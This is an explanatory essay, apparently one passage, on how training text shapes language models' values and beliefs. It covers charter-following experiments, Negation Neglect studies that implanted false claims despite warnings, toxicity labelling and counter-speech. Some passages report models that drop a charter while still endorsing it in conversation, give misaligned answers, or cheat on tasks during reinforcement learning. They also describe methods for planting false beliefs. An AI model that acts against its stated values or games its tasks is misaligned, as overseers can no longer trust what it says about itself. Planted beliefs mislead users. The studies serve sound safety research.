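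The team then replaced 164 of the charter model's examples, or 2 percent, with ones in which the AI chose profit over the charter. The model's rate of following the charter fell from 90 to 13 percent. Yet in conversation it still endorsed the charter about as often as before, so a questionnaire would not have revealed the change. McCauley and Moskalenko describe the same gap between opinion and action in people.

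Most of the results come from a single run in one artificial setting, and Baines and colleagues note that developers may have better methods than the published ones. In their experiment, though, the documents determined the model's behavior only where the examples did not already determine it.

### Politics has no agreed good examples

All these documents describe AIs, and most of the tests put the model in the role of one. In the persona formula, "You are an AI" is part of the context c, and the stories change which speaker is likely after it. The label matters a good deal. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much better when the AI in the scenario was called Claude than when it had another name. The stories about the invented being also helped somewhat when the prompt told the model it was that being.

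Partisan writing is mostly by and about people, so it isn't directly linked to the assistant. A party's manifesto should therefore affect the assistant's politics less, token for token, than articles reporting that chatbots support that party. Many articles on the web describe chatbots as left-leaning, and training on them could help cause that lean. Researchers could test this by training one copy of a model on left-wing commentary and another on an equal amount of reporting about left-wing chatbots, but no one seems to have done this.

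A bigger difference is that almost nobody disputes the answers to the dilemmas. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 picked the bad action less than 1 percent of the time when told to answer as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, and 99 percent of the time when told to answer as a misaligned one. People disagree far more about immigration and taxation. The charter experiment is closer to politics because fairness and thrift are both respectable aims. Models learned either one about equally well from the documents. The method works for whatever values a developer chooses. Anthropic writes its documents from its own constitution and Google DeepMind from its own list of traits, and a company with different politics could write others. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that people with bad values could use the technique too.

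A government or movement has less power here than a developer because it can publish stories on the web but can't choose when a model trains on them. Bad examples making up 1 percent of the text moved the base model by only six points when they were scattered through all of pretraining, while a tenth as many at the end moved it by almost thirty.

*Alignment pretraining could backfire* raises another worry, presented as speculation, that more capable models may recognise stories about well-behaved AI as fabricated and come to distrust the people who made them. One reply to the essay proposes telling the model that the stories are synthetic, and cites tests in which the reliability of a document's source made little difference. Similarly, Chinese students knew who had written their textbooks, and the books still changed their views.

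The least divisive example a developer could add is probably an assistant that explains both sides of a dispute fairly and keeps its own opinion to itself. Whether a model would keep this behavior depends on the post-training data. About 2 percent of Olmo 3's example conversations lean left. A slanted conversation isn't the same as a demonstrated decision, but 2 percent was enough to override the charter.

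## Training on text that rebuts a claim

A developer worried about a claim in the training text could leave it there and add text that argues against it. But most rebuttals state the claim before answering it, and a model learns to predict every sentence of a document, including the claim being rebutted.

In 2026, Mayne and colleagues tested the simplest kind of rebuttal, a warning that a story is false. Their models learned the story, and the warning had little effect. The researchers call this Negation Neglect.

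### A false story with a warning attached

Mayne and colleagues made up six false claims, including that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics and that Queen Elizabeth II wrote a graduate textbook on Python programming. For each claim, they generated about 10,000 documents that treated it as true. Before and after each document, they added several sentences saying the whole story was invented. They fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen3.5, an open-weight model with 397 billion parameters, on each claim's documents, and asked each copy 50 questions about its claim.

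| Documents in training | Answers that treat the claim as true |
|---|---|
| None | 2.5% |
| The story, with no warning | 92.4% |
| The story, with warnings before and after | 88.6% |
| The story, with corrections saying what really happened | 39.9% |
| Documents that deny the claim within the sentence (two claims only) | 0% and 7% |

The model could understand the warnings when it read the same documents in a prompt, where it treated the claims as true only 15.3 percent of the time. In training, repeating the warning before and after every sentence that mentioned the claim made little difference. GPT-4.1, Kimi K2.5 and a smaller Qwen model also learned the claims despite the warnings. The smaller Qwen model's belief rose from 12 percent to over 97 percent even when the training documents called the claim fictional or gave it a 3 percent chance of being true.

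Penman (2026), in *Epistemic Goggles*, found the same effect in a model with 8 billion parameters. After training on four sets of documents with warnings, the model called the content fictional only about 9 percent of the time, no more often than after training without the warnings. Two of the four sets came from Mayne and colleagues, so this is only partly an independent test. When Penman left out the warnings and used a small added network to alter the adjustments made during training, the model called the content fictional around 90 percent of the time.

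An earlier study, *Believe It or Not* (2025), found that disclaimers weakened belief in absurd claims but hardly affected belief in plausible ones. Mayne and colleagues got models to believe even the absurd ones, perhaps because they had changed how they generated documents in order to implant beliefs more strongly.

### Wordings that avoided the effect

For the false claim that Ed Sheeran won the 100m gold, corrections that named the real winner, Noah Lyles, worked better than plain warnings. Such corrections worked less well for more plausible claims. The models mostly learned that a claim was false only when the denial was part of the same sentence, as in "Ed Sheeran did not win the 100m gold".

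The 7 percent in the last row of the table is the rate of belief that Brennan Holloway, an invented man, was a dentist. The training text said he was not. The model correctly denied it in open-ended answers, but sometimes still wrote "dentist" when filling a gap in a sentence about his job. It had learned from the denials to associate his name with the profession. When the researchers stopped training on the words related to dentistry, belief fell to 1.6 percent.

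For these models, naming the real winner worked better than a separate warning, but a bare denial inside the sentence worked better than either. Only the first result fits the warehouse fire experiment, in which people kept using a claim after reading that it was false. That experiment suggested that an alternative account should work better than a bare denial. The denial inside the sentence most likely worked best because a story with a warning or a correction still contains sentences saying that Sheeran won, while a document that says he did not win contains none.

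Two claims are a small sample. Models can also misread a negation even within a single sentence. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked recent models questions such as what is *not* the capital of Spain. In 37 to 71 percent of cases, the models repeated the answer to the question without "not", such as "Madrid".

Other wordings may also help, but the evidence is limited. In an informal test described in *gabeorosan's Shortform*, attributing the story to a novelist or quoting a sceptical expert seemed to give better results. After a reader pointed out that the test used only one claim, gabeorosan agreed that the phrasing explained most of the difference.

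### Why the models ignored the warnings

Let w be the warnings and s the story. The probability a model gives to the whole document splits into two parts:

log p(w, s) = log p(w) + log p(s | w)

Training increases both the probability of the warning and the probability of the story about Sheeran that follows it. The model can increase the second probability by learning that the story follows this kind of warning, or by making the story more probable everywhere. Every document about the claim carries a warning, so the documents don't favour either solution. The two solutions give different results only when somebody asks about Sheeran without a warning in the prompt.

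Mayne and colleagues trained a model on documents about a made-up eruption of Vesuvius in 2015 and, at the same time, on 150 questions with answers that denied it. The model learned to predict the documents as well as one trained without the questions (both had a loss of 1.12), and its answers still denied the eruption. But when they dropped the questions and continued training on the documents, it soon began to answer as if the eruption had happened. They conclude that training is biased towards solutions in which the model treats the claim as true, but they don't explain where that bias comes from.

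In an informal follow-up, the same team put a summary of the claim in the prompt and trained the model to write the document, but did not train it on the summary itself. The model did not come to believe the claim at all, presumably because it could copy the claim from the prompt without storing it.

In experiments by Clarke and colleagues, models learned to link a trait to a cue only when the training set also contained similar examples without the cue. Another test could therefore add ordinary reports of the 2024 Olympic final to the training set, which might teach a model to associate the Sheeran story only with the warnings.

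### Whether it happens in pretraining

Several readers of the study doubted that the effect occurs in pretraining, since models would then treat Harry Potter as real. Mayne and colleagues replied that many pages describe Harry Potter as a character in a series of books, and that for most false claims, more pages probably give the true version. They also described a test in which half the documents supported a claim and the other half denied it within the sentence. For the more absurd claims, belief was near zero. This suggests that separate pages denying a claim may reduce belief more than a warning attached to it. But political claims are seldom as absurd as a pop star winning a sprint, and the effect was hardest to prevent for plausible claims.

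Readers also suspected that the training method might explain the result. The team used LoRA and may have adjusted its added weights faster than weights are adjusted in pretraining. The result held across the LoRA sizes they tried, but they did not test training all of the model's weights.

Another suggestion was that it is reasonable to believe a claim after reading a denial of it. A politician who denies an affair in great detail makes people wonder whether it happened, and emphatic warnings that a claim is false might likewise be evidence that there is something to deny. This can't explain why "the following is false: he won" had such a different effect from "he did not win".

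Mayne and colleagues guess that models have been trained on too few documents of this kind to learn what the warnings mean. Some evidence suggests that models could learn this. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2023) found that models absorb more from statements that seem to come from a source shown to be reliable in earlier training. However, Mayne and colleagues' small attempt to teach a model what their warnings meant had mixed or negative results.

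Retracted scientific papers are the closest natural example, because journals often leave the text online under a retraction notice. In rough early tests, some models repeated a retracted paper's conclusions when asked about its subject, but identified the paper as retracted when asked about the paper itself. Their training data may also have included copies made before the retraction, so this isn't clear evidence of Negation Neglect.

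### Warnings about bad behaviour

The effect was weaker for behaviour. Mayne and colleagues trained models on conversations in which an assistant misbehaves, each preceded by a warning not to respond this way. One Qwen model gave misaligned answers about as often as a copy trained without the warnings, especially on questions close to the training conversations, but not all the models did.

*We should study the analogy between inoculation prompting*, an online essay, points out that training on bad conversations with warnings produced less misalignment than training on unlabelled bad conversations, but more than training on good ones. Ivanov, in an online comment, estimates that the warnings prevented roughly 20 to 80 percent of the harm. Ivanov also notes that shorter training weakened the effect on factual claims, and expects later studies to find smaller effects, as often happens after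 a first result.

The essay compares these warnings with inoculation prompting, in which developers tell a model during reinforcement learning that it may cheat on its tasks, then remove the permission. (Inoculation in people works by warning them instead.) In one test that Ivanov cites, inoculation prompting cut later cheating from 79 to 37 percent. Why this label works fairly well when labels on false stories fail is a puzzle. Perhaps a label limits how far a behaviour spreads without stopping the model from learning it. If so, labelling an extremist manifesto might protect a model's general character, but the model would still absorb the manifesto's claims.

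### Labels throughout pretraining

Two older studies applied labels during pretraining, with more success. In *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023) scored their training text for toxicity with Perspective API. They put a sentence such as "This is a toxic post" before 90 percent of the toxic passages, and its opposite before 90 percent of the least toxic ones. When a test prompt began with the "non-toxic" sentence, a model trained this way was 61 percent less likely than an ordinary model to write at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts per prompt. Replacing the toxic passages with harmless text reduced that likelihood by only 17 percent. These models had up to 1.3 billion parameters, and one with 8.3 billion showed a similar gap.

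In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens. They put a marker before each sentence to class it as good or bad. When they started the model's output with the "good" marker, its average toxicity score was 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for an ordinary model. Introducing the markers only halfway through training worked less well, so they seem to help more when they are there from the start.

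In both studies, the same classifier labelled the text and scored the results. The models may partly have learned to avoid what that classifier detects, and might still produce insults it misses.

These labels differ from the warnings about Sheeran in two ways. First, harmless text was labeled too, which gave the models a contrast to learn from. Second, the researchers put the label for harmless text in the prompt, where it became part of the context c in the persona formula and made a polite speaker more likely. When Prabhumoye and colleagues left that label out of the prompt, most of the benefit disappeared. The labels steer the model's output but don't remove its ability to produce toxic text, and Prabhumoye and colleagues acknowledge that anyone can use the "toxic" label instead.

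### Rewriting the harmful page

Maini and colleagues rewrote harmful text for pretraining and found that models trained on it resisted harmful requests better. They scored web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 and had Llama 3.1 8B rewrite those that scored 1 to 3, in formats such as podcasts and classroom lectures. One original was the caption of a postcard showing the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. In the new version, a child asks about the picture and a parent explains what lynching was and why it was wrong.

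Maini and colleagues turned the worst pages into conversations in which an assistant declines a request and explains why, and then turned those into moral lessons. In their test, the refusals reduced the rate of compliance with harmful requests the most, by 8.5 percentage points. The rewritten pages and the moral lessons each reduced it by about five points.

The rewriting instructions required an explicit disclaimer before sensitive ideas and sentences that were each safe to read on their own. Given the results in Negation Neglect (Mayne and colleagues), the disclaimer probably did little. A denial inside a sentence meets the second requirement, unlike a warning at the top of the page. Nobody has tested the two instructions separately, and the experiment that used them measured refusals, not beliefs.

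Maini and colleagues also tagged unsafe passages. Models complied with about 8 percent of harmful requests when the tag was used in pretraining, compared with about 30 percent when it was used only in later fine-tuning. As in the study by Korbak and colleagues, tagging worked better when it started early in training. After training, a program can also use the tag to filter output by discarding the continuations that the model is most likely to follow with the tag.

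### Counter-speech as training text

No one appears to have published an experiment that added counter-speech against hateful or extremist text to a pretraining mixture and measured the effect. The existing collections of counter-speech are small and serve narrower purposes. Cima and colleagues trained a model to write replies using one collection of 500 pairs of hateful posts and answers and another of 5,020 Reddit conversations. The largest collection is probably *ProsocialDialog* (Kim, Yu and colleagues, 2022), which has 58,000 dialogues for training a chatbot to object to unethical or biased remarks. The chatbot trained on it gave more socially acceptable answers than other models of the time.

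Counter-speech has also helped train a classifier. In *Detecting Unintended Social Bias in Toxic Language Datasets* (2022), a bias detector tended to flag comments just for mentioning Muslims or Black people. Adding counter-speech to its training data reduced the problem, probably because counter-speech mentions the same groups without hostility.

Counter-speech written for people may be poor training text because it depends on the post it answers. *Alternative Speech* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2024) prints four hateful posts with expert replies. One post claims that Muslims want to stop people walking dogs in public, and the reply calls this fake news. As training text, this exchange is an intact false claim followed by a separate denial, the arrangement that failed in the Sheeran experiment. Another post claims that Jews control Hollywood and have films banned. The reply defends banning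 harmful content, "whoever does it", without disputing the claim.

Lee and colleagues propose rewriting the hateful sentence instead, so that "LGBTs just want to brainwash our children" becomes "LGBTs just want our children to learn about diversity". Nine people rated from 1 to 5 how much each kind of reply might improve the speaker's views. The rewritten sentences scored 2.85, ordinary counter-narratives 2.69, and the two together 3.65. With so few raters, the first two scores are practically the same.

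Nobody has trained a model on these rewritten sentences, but they would give it another way to continue the same opening, as rival accounts would. A related method, counterfactual data augmentation, trains models on text with the opposite bias. *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) describes a version that uses sentences contradicting common stereotypes.

Developers could also keep the original pairs and train the model only on the replies. The hateful post would still be in the model's context, but the model would not learn to predict it. The informal test with the summary in the prompt suggests this could work.

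### Three answers to a rumour about arson

During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts said that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. The police said they had taken legal action against 183 people but had charged only 24 of them with deliberately lighting fires. A developer could include three kinds of answer to the Facebook claim in the training text.

- **Denial:** "Police did not arrest 183 people for arson."
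- **Rebuttal with reasons:** "Posts say that police arrested 183 people for arson. In fact, 183 people faced legal action, and only 24 were charged over deliberately lit fires."
- **Rival account:** "Police have charged 24 people over fires they allegedly lit on purpose."

The denial is safe by the standard of the Sheeran experiment, but it gives the model no other account of the fires and still links the number 183 with arson. The rebuttal is the most useful to a human reader, but it states the rumour in a complete clause, much like the documents with corrections, and belief was still 39.9 percent after training on those. The rival account doesn't repeat the rumour, but someone who asks about the 183 arrests may not learn that the figure is wrong.

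Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, tested something close to the rival account. They trained copies of a Qwen model on passages that varied the number of people (24 or 183) and the wording (charges over deliberate fires, or arrests for arson). Among copies trained on the arrest wording, 58 percent of answers said that people had been arrested for arson when the number was 24, and 67 percent when it was 183. Copies trained on the charges wording gave 24 answers, none of which said this. Correcting only the number would therefore have left most of the rumour in place.

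With the real posts, 15 of 36 model answers mentioned arson arrests after training on the misleading version, 3 after a corrected version and 1 after neutral text. Each copy trained on only one version, so these results show that an accurate account is mostly harmless. They don't show whether it can displace a rumour the model has also trained on. Testing that would require training copies on the same misleading posts plus an equal amount of one of the three answers.

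Tian and Rizoiu did test later correction, but with simpler claims. They trained a model on false capitals, such as Berlin for France, and then on the true ones. When asked directly, the model preferred the true capital at least 96 percent of the time. They also tested it with a game in which a program uses the model's yes-or-no answers to pick the capital from eight cities. The program was right only 10.8 percent of the time, slightly worse than guessing. It was right 88.4 percent of the time with a model that had the same further training but had never been trained on the false capitals.

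This looks like the continued influence of false claims in people, but it seems to have a different cause. The model picked the false capital on only 25 of 825 boards, so it had not simply retained the false answer. The conflicting training had apparently damaged its ability to answer that kind of question at all. The damage was much smaller when the false statements had been added alongside true ones instead of replacing them, and the model was then right 82.7 percent of the time after correction. Web text is closer to this second case because the corpus usually contains the true version of a claim too.
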